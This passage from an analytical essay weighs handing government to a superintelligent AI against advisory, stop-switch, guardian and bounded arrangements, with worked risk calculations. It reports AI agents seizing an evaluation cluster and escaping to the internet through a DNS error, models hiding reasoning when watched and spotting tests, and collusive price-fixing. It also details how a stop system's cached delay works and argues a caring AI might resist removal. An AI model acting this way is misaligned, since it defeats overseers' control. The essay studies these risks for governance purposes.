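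Millemaci and colleagues found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to reach any given score. After allowing for differences such as geography and religion, democracies scored at least 0.85 standard deviations higher in every decade. They conclude that fast growth under autocracy probably came from rulers' self-interest. Singapore scored well, so benevolent autocrats may exist, but they are too few to show what a benevolent AI would do.

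Good results are also weak evidence that a particular ruler governs well. Easterly reports in *Benevolent Autocrats* that growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders. The same leader, with the same character and ideas, may preside over a boom and then a slump five years later. The public should therefore be slow to credit an AI for a prosperous first decade.

Several causes of failure among autocrats might not apply to an AI. It would have no relatives to enrich, and it wouldn't grow old or need to appoint incompetent people for their loyalty. It would also be harder to deceive about plain facts. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests and the state took grain based on those figures. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. An AI could have estimated the harvests from satellite pictures, though it would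 still struggle to learn what frightened people thought of its policies.

The record contains no permanent rulers, since every autocrat in it could die or fall to a coup. After the famine, Mao's colleagues took over much of economic policy, and his death in 1976 opened the way to larger reforms. The evidence therefore probably overstates how often a wise AI would make a serious mistake and understates how long the mistake would last.

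### How much less often the AI would have to err

Frequency and duration can be traded off with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a ruler has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking a serious wrong turn. The chance of at least one in 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395,

or about 40 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. An AI could plausibly be that much more reliable than a human government, which sounds like a strong case for it.

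Suppose that an error lasts 4 years on average under a ruler people can remove, about one electoral term, and 25 years under a permanent one. If each errs once a century, the permanent ruler spends about six times as long in error (25 ÷ 4), so it would have to err about six times less often to break even. An AI with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of error would meet that standard, with 2.5 years of error per century, but an AI only three times as reliable as the removable ruler would not, with more than 8 years.

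The assumed durations matter a great deal. Imam and Temple's work supports the idea that errors last longer under rulers people can't remove, but it doesn't give these durations. Four years may also be too short an estimate for errors under elected governments. The 1885 law under which England prosecuted gay men stayed in force through more than 20 general elections. If errors under elected governments last 12 years on average, the AI only has to err about half as often.

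The calculation also treats every year of error as equally bad, although an AI ruling the whole world could make the same mistake everywhere at once. And an average of 25 years could describe a ruler whose errors all last 25 years, or one that makes nineteen errors lasting 4 years each and one lasting 424 years.

If an error under the AI lasted forever, there would be no break-even point of this kind, because a lower risk would only postpone the error. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 years is 63 per cent. The AI's defenders can fairly answer that it would keep improving. If the risk were 5 per cent in the first 50 years and halved in each 50 years after that, the total risk could never exceed 10 per cent. But the risk would keep falling only if the AI became more reliable about the things it got wrong at the start.

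### Whether a wise AI would correct itself

An AI that corrected its own mistakes wouldn't need voters to do it. It would have no pride to protect or party to hold together. It could have tried the tutoring scheme in one town in ten, followed the children into adulthood, and abandoned the idea if they turned out badly. Governments could run such trials too, but a minister who expects to be in office for two years has little reason to start a twenty-year study. The AI could also have thousands of copies of itself look for faults in its policies.

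This reply is convincing for factual mistakes. Fresh copies might even catch the AI deceiving itself, much as fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised evidence that the original had explained away.

Mistakes about what matters are harder for the AI to detect. If it judged childhood by exam results and contentment, and the tutored children did well on both, it would consider its trial a success, and so would every copy that shared its standard. Checking it against a reloaded original wouldn't help either, since that would only confirm that its values hadn't changed. Rost notes that an institution's decay is hard to detect from within. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this if the fault is in the AI's own objective.

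People usually discover such faults by arguing with someone who has different values. MacAskill thinks that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against opponents, and that a dictator never has to face this pressure. A benevolent AI could choose to invite critics and publish their arguments, but it would still decide whether the critics had won.

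Kindness could make the AI less willing to give up power. MacAskill points out that leaving one's values unprotected can seem reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later. An AI that cared about people would have the same worry about whoever replaced it. If it was sure its policies were right, it would see a campaign to remove it as a threat to the people it was protecting.

Rost leaves open the most hopeful version of the reply, that a capable enough AI would conclude for itself that it should accept correction, because people's trust helps it govern well. But such an AI would want people to have the ability to overrule it already in place before anything went wrong, since they couldn't rebuild that ability during a crisis. It would therefore have no good reason to ask for full rule.

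## Arrangements that give the AI less power

People could refuse to give a superintelligence full rule and still use it. They could take its advice, let it act while they kept the ability to stop it, give it one narrow job, or let it govern somewhere else. These arrangements differ in how many of the benefits they keep and how easily they could grow into full rule.

### An adviser that is nearly always right

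An AI that only advises can still provide the benefits that depend on knowledge alone, such as better diagnoses and new drug designs. It can't provide those that depend on overruling people, and it may leave people less independent than they expect. Rost thinks advising stays separate from deciding only while the adviser is not much more capable than the people it advises. Judges in Wisconsin can disagree with COMPAS because they can form their own opinion of an offender. They also have good reason to disagree, since researchers later found that the program predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

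A minister would find it hard to justify overruling a superintelligent adviser. Suppose she answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the adviser answers 99 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 21 questions in 100, and the adviser will be right in about 96 per cent of those cases (0.198 ÷ 0.206). A conscientious minister would notice this and stop overruling the adviser, which would then be making the decisions even though she still signed them.

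Asking the adviser only for forecasts would slow this down. A council thinking of closing a village school could ask how much money it would save, how long the bus journeys would be and how many families would move away. The council would decide for itself whether the saving was worth it, and residents could later check the forecasts against what happened. The adviser could still choose which effects to mention, so the opposition and the local newspaper should also be able to question it, and preferably a second adviser from a different company. Amodei favours a similar role for AI. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes him on how it could gather citizens' opinions and help them find compromises.

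An AI adviser with no access to payments or machines can't enforce anything, so it would most likely gain full control through officials' habit of accepting its advice. Governments could publish how often officials reject that advice. If a ministry had accepted 9,998 of the last 10,000 recommendations, the public could ask whether officials there still read them. Mowshowitz mentions a related proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for the government to receive reports on how much of the relevant work AI already does by itself.

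### A powerful AI with a stop switch

Many of the benefits depend on the AI taking action. People could let it run laboratories and building sites while keeping the ability to stop it. It could then still do most of what an AI can do with permission. AI companies already try to keep this control over weaker models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. It followed two accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compares this to the early stages of an AI takeover. On 20 September, a model in training exploited an error in the settings for DNS, the internet's address book, and gained limited internet access. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*,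 on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Its frontier models now train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation.

OpenAI has also built a central system, Control Room, for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the steps. Every research job that uses an AI agent needs an approved safety case and gets an ID number from Control Room. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that number. To stop the job, a monitoring system has Control Room cancel the number, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software briefly stores Control Room's earlier answers to cope with the volume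 of requests, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request.

That last feature is the best part of the design. It works like a train's dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system triggers a stop, so a fast switch doesn't help with conduct that nobody has noticed. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false tip.

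A switch also works only if people can manage without the AI. OpenAI could tolerate losing 11 days of training, but a country whose hospitals and pensions ran on an AI might not cope without it for even half a day. The country would have to keep a slower manual service ready and regularly practise switching to it. Isolation has a similar drawback, because it is strictest where the model is least useful. IT之家 reports that once OpenAI's staff start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. The company then relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

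Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people could keep control of much stronger models by using AI to monitor AI. In Mowshowitz's summary, aligned AIs would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks companies will quickly lose control on the present path. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz complains that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

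Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He would probably slow AI development now, until people have the security and governance they need to slow it later.

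A country that slowed down alone might fall behind its rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's solution, in which the United States and China regulate AI together. Plan A is a year-by-year story running to 2040 in which America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would and sometimes try to thwart the plan. It is openly a wish list, so it is better evidence of what control would require than of whether people will achieve it. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks people must keep the leading role in world affairs, but admits it is difficult to describe how they would do so alongside vastly superhuman machines.

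### The people holding the switch

Keeping humans in control of AI doesn't settle which humans control it. In an October 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that would-be tyrants fail in a democracy because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the army, and both believe in democratic rule. In March 1920, for example, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days. If AI had run the power stations and the ministries, Kapp could have held out without the workers and civil servants.

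Kulveit and colleagues add that a government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from. Automated forces would weaken that restraint, and an AI that predicted unrest might let the state stop a protest before it put pressure on anyone.

In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AIs that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would spread as ministries and armies adopted them. Or a few people with sole use of the most capable AIs could have them plan a coup and design weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that outsiders could capture an automated army through a cyberattack. The plotters would also face a risk, because an AI able to seize a country for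 them might keep control of it.

Alexander doubts that dividing command of an AI army would prevent this. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve its orders, they could agree to rule together. He also considers requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve every order with their own cryptographic keys. In the United States, even an order to return fire would then need nearly 90 million approvals, and he thinks nobody is likely to set up such a system.

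He may underrate shared command. Suppose each of three keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join a coup in any four-year term. If the president alone is in command, there is about a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) that a willing president takes office within a century. If all three have to agree and they decide independently, the chance that all three are willing in the same term falls to about 2.5 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁵) over a century. But it rises to about 22 per cent over 1,000 years, which supports Alexander's point that a dictator has to win only once. Most of the protection also disappears if the president can choose the other two.

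### A guardian that only stops coups

Alexander's alternative is to make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, with no person or group able to turn them against it. He calls this "Kemalist AI" after Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Its army long saw itself as the guardian of his principles. The AIs would refuse to help a tyrant, as human soldiers sometimes do now. Alexander accepts that this is a form of handover, the weakest in his essay, because the government would ultimately rest on the AIs' values. But he thinks relying on human soldiers is much the same, only less final.

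A guardian of this kind would leave taxes and schools to elected governments. It would protect against a permanent dictatorship but would not cure diseases. People would also have to trust it a great deal, because it would command the weapons.

The Turkish army's record is a warning against giving a guardian the power to remove governments. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and forced others out in 1971 and 1997. After the 1960 coup, the new regime hanged the deposed prime minister, Adnan Menderes. A guardian that could only refuse orders would be safer. It could refuse to fire on parliament, but it couldn't arrest a president. It would still need judgment about when to refuse. Britain was due to hold a general election by late 1940, but Parliament repeatedly postponed it because of the war, and it wasn't held until 1945. A guardian trained to treat a postponed election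 as a coup might have stopped obeying Churchill during the Blitz.

Whoever builds the guardian also decides what the guardian treats as democracy. A smaller dispute over who sets an AI's rules has already happened. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use the company's AI for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, complained about depending on a supplier that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued.

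Many people would prefer Anthropic's limits to none, but no voter chose them. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that developers should train AI to respect liberty, but someone would still have to decide whose idea of liberty to use. An AI trained on a libertarian's idea might treat a steep wealth tax as tyranny, while one trained on a socialist's might treat the sale of public hospitals the same way.

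A legislature could write and publish the guardian's rules, ideally with the support of opposing parties. Outside examiners would then have to confirm that the AI had no hidden loyalty, which they can't yet do reliably even with much weaker models. Deciding how the rules could be changed later might be even harder. If a simple majority could rewrite them, a president who controlled that majority could turn the guardian into a private army, but rules that nobody could change would make one generation's idea of democracy permanent.

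The guardian could also become a ruler by being popular. Alexander asks why people who trusted honest AI soldiers would keep corrupt politicians in charge of them. He then proposes a constitutional amendment allowing an AI to run for president. He imagines a 2028 election between four human politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, which can't lie, wants nothing for itself and shares more of the voter's opinions than any rival does. He sees the state as a service provider, and thinks people should use robots as legislators if they do the job better, just as they would use robots to collect rubbish.

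The comparison supports the case for an AI that voters could replace after four years, since a council can also dismiss the contractor that collects its rubbish. It is much less reassuring if the contractor and the army are both copies of the same AI. Alexander's example also assumes that the AI is perfectly aligned, which is what voters would find hardest to check.

### A narrow job with an end date

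Rost describes an AI with real authority but a limited mandate. It would have to meet five conditions:

1. The AI is far more capable than any person or institution across many areas of government, and has a defined role alongside other levels of government.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a particular field, such as checking compliance with treaties or monitoring threats to human survival.
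3. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything they haven't explicitly delegated.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The mandate expires unless people renew it at regular intervals.

Rost defines this arrangement to evaluate it, not to recommend it, and thinks it would still fail most of his tests for a role in government. But it would keep some of the benefits that an AI that only gives advice couldn't provide. For instance, an AI inspector could verify that two hostile states had both destroyed their warheads without having any power over their schools.

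The mandate could still grow through gradual delegation, emergencies or vague boundaries. Rost warns that these three pressures would operate together. He suggests independent review of the boundaries, emergency plans written in advance and a constitution that makes further delegation difficult. He also thinks the AI should work only where people can judge its results, which would favour counting warheads over deciding what children learn.

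Requiring regular renewal of the AI's mandate is a weaker protection than it might seem. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it every year more than 45 years later. A rule that the mandate lapses unless a legislature votes to continue it helps, because inaction then removes power from the AI. But legislators would have little choice but to renew it if nobody else could do the work. A country could keep the choice open by having people do the work without the AI for one month a year. The month might go badly, but the staff would stay in practice and everyone would see how much the AI was contributing.

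### Several AIs that check one another

Rost analyses a single AI for simplicity, but thinks any workable proposal would probably need several AIs with different objectives. They could share the work of government or inspect each other on behalf of different countries. For example, two rival states could each let the other's AI search its laboratories for weapons, provided the AI reported only breaches of agreed limits.

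There is a strong case for fast oversight, since no human committee could follow a superintelligence in real time. In *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira debates Craig Kaplan, an AI designer who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent. Kaplan thinks a network of AIs could help bring this below 0.01 per cent, because the AIs could check one another's work faster than humans can think.

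Cutting the risk of disaster from 10 to 0.01 per cent makes it 1,000 times less likely. Three checkers that each missed one dangerous act in ten would achieve this if their mistakes were independent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if all the checkers shared a blind spot covering one dangerous act in a hundred, the risk would fall less than a hundredfold, however many more people added.

The AIs might also work together against people. Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business, and AIs that were supposed to compete for public approval could similarly find reasons to cooperate. If they didn't cooperate, one might overpower the others. Shapira and Kaplan disagreed about whether peaceful AIs could survive alongside one that wanted to conquer the universe.

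A council of AIs could deliver nearly all the benefits of full rule by a single AI, but it might be no easier for people to remove. They would have a better chance if they could replace its members one at a time and the remaining members were willing to enforce each replacement.

Alexander suggests going much further and giving every citizen an AI representative. A citizen would train hers by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite political commentator and a few points of disagreement. The AI would vote as she would if she were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's AI. She could override it on any issue. This would help because few voters have time to read legislation. Alexander says that in California, interest groups try to hide subsidies for themselves in ballot proposals with attractive titles.

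This arrangement spreads power more widely than any other arrangement for governing with AI. It could still concentrate power in practice if one company supplied most of the AI representatives, since a flaw or secret loyalty in its model would affect most of the votes. And a citizen who overrode her AI on only two of thousands of votes a year would leave almost all the decisions to it.

### Humans keep the solar system

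Under Adelstein's deal, humans would keep control of the resources near Earth, which could mean the whole solar system, and AIs would direct the rest of the universe they could reach.

Both sides could get most of what they wanted. The sun gives out about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so people could become very rich. Forethought's interview with Adelstein discussed whether people would run out of selfish wishes in a world with advanced AI. If they did, a second star would add little to anyone's life. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so those who care most about digital minds would lose almost nothing by leaving one to humans.

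Such an agreement would be hard to enforce. The United States ratified more than 350 treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. Humanity would be relying on much stronger neighbours to keep their word for millions of years, which is a trust handoff even if no AI has any authority on Earth. People would still have to decide how much power to give the AIs that ran their own hospitals and armies, and people could still mistreat digital minds inside the solar system.

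The deal would be very hard to undo, because people who changed their minds couldn't call back self-copying probes that had already left for other stars. The Forethought interview also covered whether any handover should be reversible or whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast". Odysseus did this so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, but his commitment was temporary, because his crew would untie him afterwards.

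### Trust too early, decisions too late

The AI Futures Project expects people to trust AIs too early, but also to wait too long before letting them make decisions. Its members think officials will keep a human in the loop long after doing so mostly causes delays. For a while, AIs might control their own data centres and improve themselves while people refused AI help that could prevent serious harm. The group isn't confident about this, and it accepts that such a period might make sense because an honest AI could still have the wrong priorities.

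The prediction is plausible because handing decisions to an AI is easier to notice than handing it trust. A minister knows when an AI is taking over her job and can object. A trust handoff doesn't need anyone's approval and could happen during routine work, such as when a company lets a model rewrite its security software.

Some evidence supports the first half. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI changed its rules in 2025 so that it could relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

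Companies do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did for 11 days in September. Amodei says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. Evidence for the second half of the prediction is weaker, because nobody has a good record of which government decisions an AI would have made better.

If the group is right, people should try to do the reverse. They could let an AI set bus timetables or hospital rotas well before they let it control networks, weapons or the training of its successor. Passengers would quickly notice a bad timetable, and running the buses wouldn't help the AI resist correction.

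The arrangements compare as follows if people can't be sure that the AI is benevolent.

| Arrangement | Benefits it keeps | Risks that remain | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Diagnoses, designs and forecasts | People ignore good advice, or stop questioning any of it | Yes, while some of them can still judge without it |
| Powerful AI under human control | Most gains that need permission to act | Misconduct that nobody notices, or a coup by the people in control | Yes, while essential services can run without it |
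| Guardian against coups | Protection of elected government | It misjudges what a coup is, or serves its builders' values | Probably not, if it commands the only army |
| Bounded mandate with renewal | Treaty inspection and protection against a few extreme dangers | The mandate grows, or renewal becomes routine | At each renewal, if someone else can do the work |
| Several AIs in government | Nearly everything full rule offers | Shared blind spots, collusion, or conquest by one of them | Only if people can replace them one at a time |
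| An AI representative for each citizen | Better-informed laws, with power widely spread | One supplier's flaw affects most votes | Yes, while citizens pay attention and officials obey their votes |
| Humans keep the solar system | Wealth for people, and most of the value that Adelstein hopes for elsewhere | Nobody can make the AIs keep the bargain | No, once the probes have left |
| Full rule | Everything the AI is able and willing to provide | Deception, mistaken values and permanent errors | Only if the AI agrees |

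## Putting benefits and risks into one calculation

Full rule would keep every benefit the AI could provide but also the worst risks, so people need a way to judge how much risk the extra benefits are worth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures benefits and risks in years of life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will certainly kill him later. Bostrom asks when people should launch a superintelligence, not whether they should obey it, so his model needs some changes before it fits the offer.

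### Forty years against 1,400

The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, each person would have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any given year and would live another 1,400 years on average. Suppose that launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Expected life after the launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if

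x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 0.971.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of death is below 97 per cent. The limit is so high because success would give people 1,400 years instead of 40, so they would break even if only one launch in 35 succeeded. If success gave them 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent.

Bostrom's general rule also allows life after the launch to be better or worse than life now. Launching is worthwhile if

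x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence, and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch. A person whose yearly chance of dying stays at m lives for 1 ÷ m years on average, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. The symbols q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If success gave people 60 years, making each year twice as good as a year now would raise the limit from 33 to 67 per cent.

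### Launching later

People could also wait. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but about one person in 40 dies before the launch. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch once the risk falls below

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent would reach it in eight months.

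The table gives the best delay for several starting risks. The second figure in each cell is for people who discount the future by 3 per cent a year, so they value a year of life less the further away it is.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 2.6 / 2.6 years |
| 50% | None / 29 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years |
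| 80% | 14 / 76 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |

In the model without discounting, if the risk is 50 per cent and safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. Waiting a year would cut the risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in that time. The best delay is also short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done. A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and safety improves slowly, but still fast enough to justify the wait.

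Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At 3 per cent a year, they are worth about as much as 33 years lived now, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. If the choice is to launch at once or never, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be so much better that impatient people don't want to wait for it.

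The offer assumes that the superintelligence already exists. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after that point, since researchers can then study the real system and use its help. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause in his eight scenarios ranges from under four months to about four years. He recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a badly designed pause could lead people to continue the work in secret, or could never end.

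He also models safety tests. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and raise the risk slightly, because good results allow people to launch sooner. In this model, an AI that would cause a catastrophe 80 per cent of the time fails 80 per cent of its tests. A deceptive superintelligence that recognised the tests would pass nearly all of them, so testing would probably achieve less for the offer than it does in the model.

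### Money and years of life

Even enormous wealth may justify only a small risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that each year of using advanced AI makes people 10 per cent richer and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says the risk figure is invented. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of death therefore costs people the equivalent of 6 per cent of their consumption, less than the 10 per cent they gain. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when it is worth ten times their consumption, because the risk then costs them the full 10 per cent they gain.

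How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction and, if they survived, end up 55 times richer. Jones also considers people for whom extra money loses its value faster, so that no fortune could raise their welfare above a certain ceiling. They should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, neither group should use the AI at all.

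In a second model, people face the whole risk once, at the start. People whose welfare has a ceiling would accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth, and only 7.1 per cent for infinite wealth. But they would accept 29 per cent if the AI gave them fast growth and also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In Jones's models, an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a model in which the danger grows with the economy. It similarly concludes that if extra consumption quickly loses its value, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth.

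Someone judging the offer should therefore be wary if its main attraction is wealth. Longer life is a much better reason to take a risk, though many medical gains are possible without an AI ruler.

### What the 97 per cent means

Bostrom's figure drew many objections in the comments on an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Some readers took it to mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. Bostrom replied that this reading would be highly misleading. The figure shows only that superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, under assumptions that leave out much of what matters. Bostrom writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

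One reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, and the reader thought the first was worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would give people very unequal lives. His first point is less reassuring about the offer, because a majority that accepted it would be deliberately imposing the risk on everyone who had voted no.

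Jones notes that his models treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could justify more caution.

Other readers objected that the model counts only people who are alive now. One compared this to working out what someone should do if they wanted to survive and didn't mind killing others. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others and that it helps to study one part of a complicated question at a time. Häggström calls such a disclaimer a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part first. It is reasonable to study one moral view separately, but a policymaker who remembered only the 97 per cent figure would have badly misunderstood the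 paper.

Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people want more than years of healthy life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom said he had considered family feeling and expects it to roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might want to delay the launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to hurry it for hers. He also thought AI could explain the world to people better than anyone does now. He said the wish that humanity should survive belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write. His calculation therefore leaves out the strongest reason many people have for caution. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

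One reader also thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, since Bostrom could as easily have chosen a billion. Bostrom agreed that it was only an illustration, but said that in his fuller models even a billion years wouldn't always justify an immediate launch. The arithmetic of discounting supports his point, because at 3 per cent a year a life that never ended would be worth about 33.3 years lived now, only slightly more than a life of 1,400 years would be.

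Another reader thought Bostrom had missed an outcome worse than death, in which a powerful few control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. When someone objected that masters with better machines would have no economic use for servants, the reader replied that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. Accepting the offer could lead to a similar outcome without a human master, because an AI with the wrong idea of welfare could keep people alive for centuries in conditions they hated.

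### Full rule compared with an adviser

The 97 per cent limit comes from comparing a superintelligence with no superintelligence. Someone who has received the offer has a better alternative, which is to use the AI as an adviser. Suppose that an adviser would let people live for 1,000 years on average, with a 5 per cent risk that it escaped control and killed everyone. Its expected value is 0.95 × 1,000, or 950 years. Suppose also that full rule would give people 1,400 years, because the AI could prevent deaths that advice alone could not. These figures, like those in the rest of this example, are illustrative. Full rule is better only if

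(1 − x) × 1,400 > 950,

which requires a risk below 32 per cent. That is about a third of the limit that applies when the alternative is no superintelligence at all.

The calculation so far gives no weight to freedom. If a year under full rule is worth only 0.8 of a year lived freely, the 1,400 years count as 1,120, and the limit falls to 15 per cent. If the adviser could provide 1,200 years instead of 1,000, it would be worth 1,140, which is more than 1,120, so people who value freedom this much should refuse full rule even if it carried no risk.

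The limit is lower still if full rule could produce lives worse than death. Suppose a bad ruler might keep people alive for 1,400 years, with each year as bad as a year under a good ruler would be good. Each percentage point of the risk of such a ruler would then count as much as two points of the risk of death. With a 5 per cent chance of a ruler this bad and no discount for lost freedom, the limit on the risk of death falls from 32 to 22 per cent.

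An average also hides differences between people. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and so should generally prefer an earlier launch. Suppose the adviser's cures would arrive five years later than the ruler's, because governments took time to act on its advice. A woman of 90 might have about a one-in-three chance of living that long. The adviser would therefore be worth only about 320 years to her, and she could accept a risk of up to about 77 per cent to get the ruler. Her 20-year-old great-grandson would almost certainly live to receive the cures either way, so his limit would stay near 32 per cent. If the risk were 50 per cent, voting for the ruler would be sensible for her but not for him.

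### The value of waiting

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI is benevolent. Accepting the offer from a benevolent AI would be worth +100 on some scale of welfare, accepting it from any other AI would be worth −200, and refusing would be worth 0. These figures are illustrative too. The expected value of accepting now is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

That is better than refusing forever. But if people could wait for a perfect test, and waiting reduced the benefit by a tenth, to 90, they would accept only an AI that passed. A malevolent AI would fail, so the expected value would be 0.8 × 90, or 72. The test is worth waiting for even though four in five AIs would pass it, because it prevents the very large loss from accepting a malevolent one.

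Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. If the test were useless, waiting would only reduce the benefit. People who accepted the AI afterwards would get 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200, or 32, which is worse than accepting now.

An imperfect test can still be worth waiting for. If a benevolent AI always passes, waiting is better than accepting now as long as the test catches more than one bad AI in five. The weak test considered earlier, which a benevolent AI passes 99 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 90 per cent, catches too few. Waiting for it would be worth about 35, less than the 40 from accepting now. If people could run ten independent tests of this kind without losing more by waiting, and required the AI to pass all of them, the value would rise to about 51. If the AI would either pass all ten or fail all ten, the value would stay at about 35.

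The case for accepting now also depends heavily on the starting figure of 80 per cent. Below 67 per cent, the expected loss from accepting exceeds the expected gain, so refusing is better. At 60 per cent, accepting now is worth −20, but waiting for a perfect test is still worth 54.

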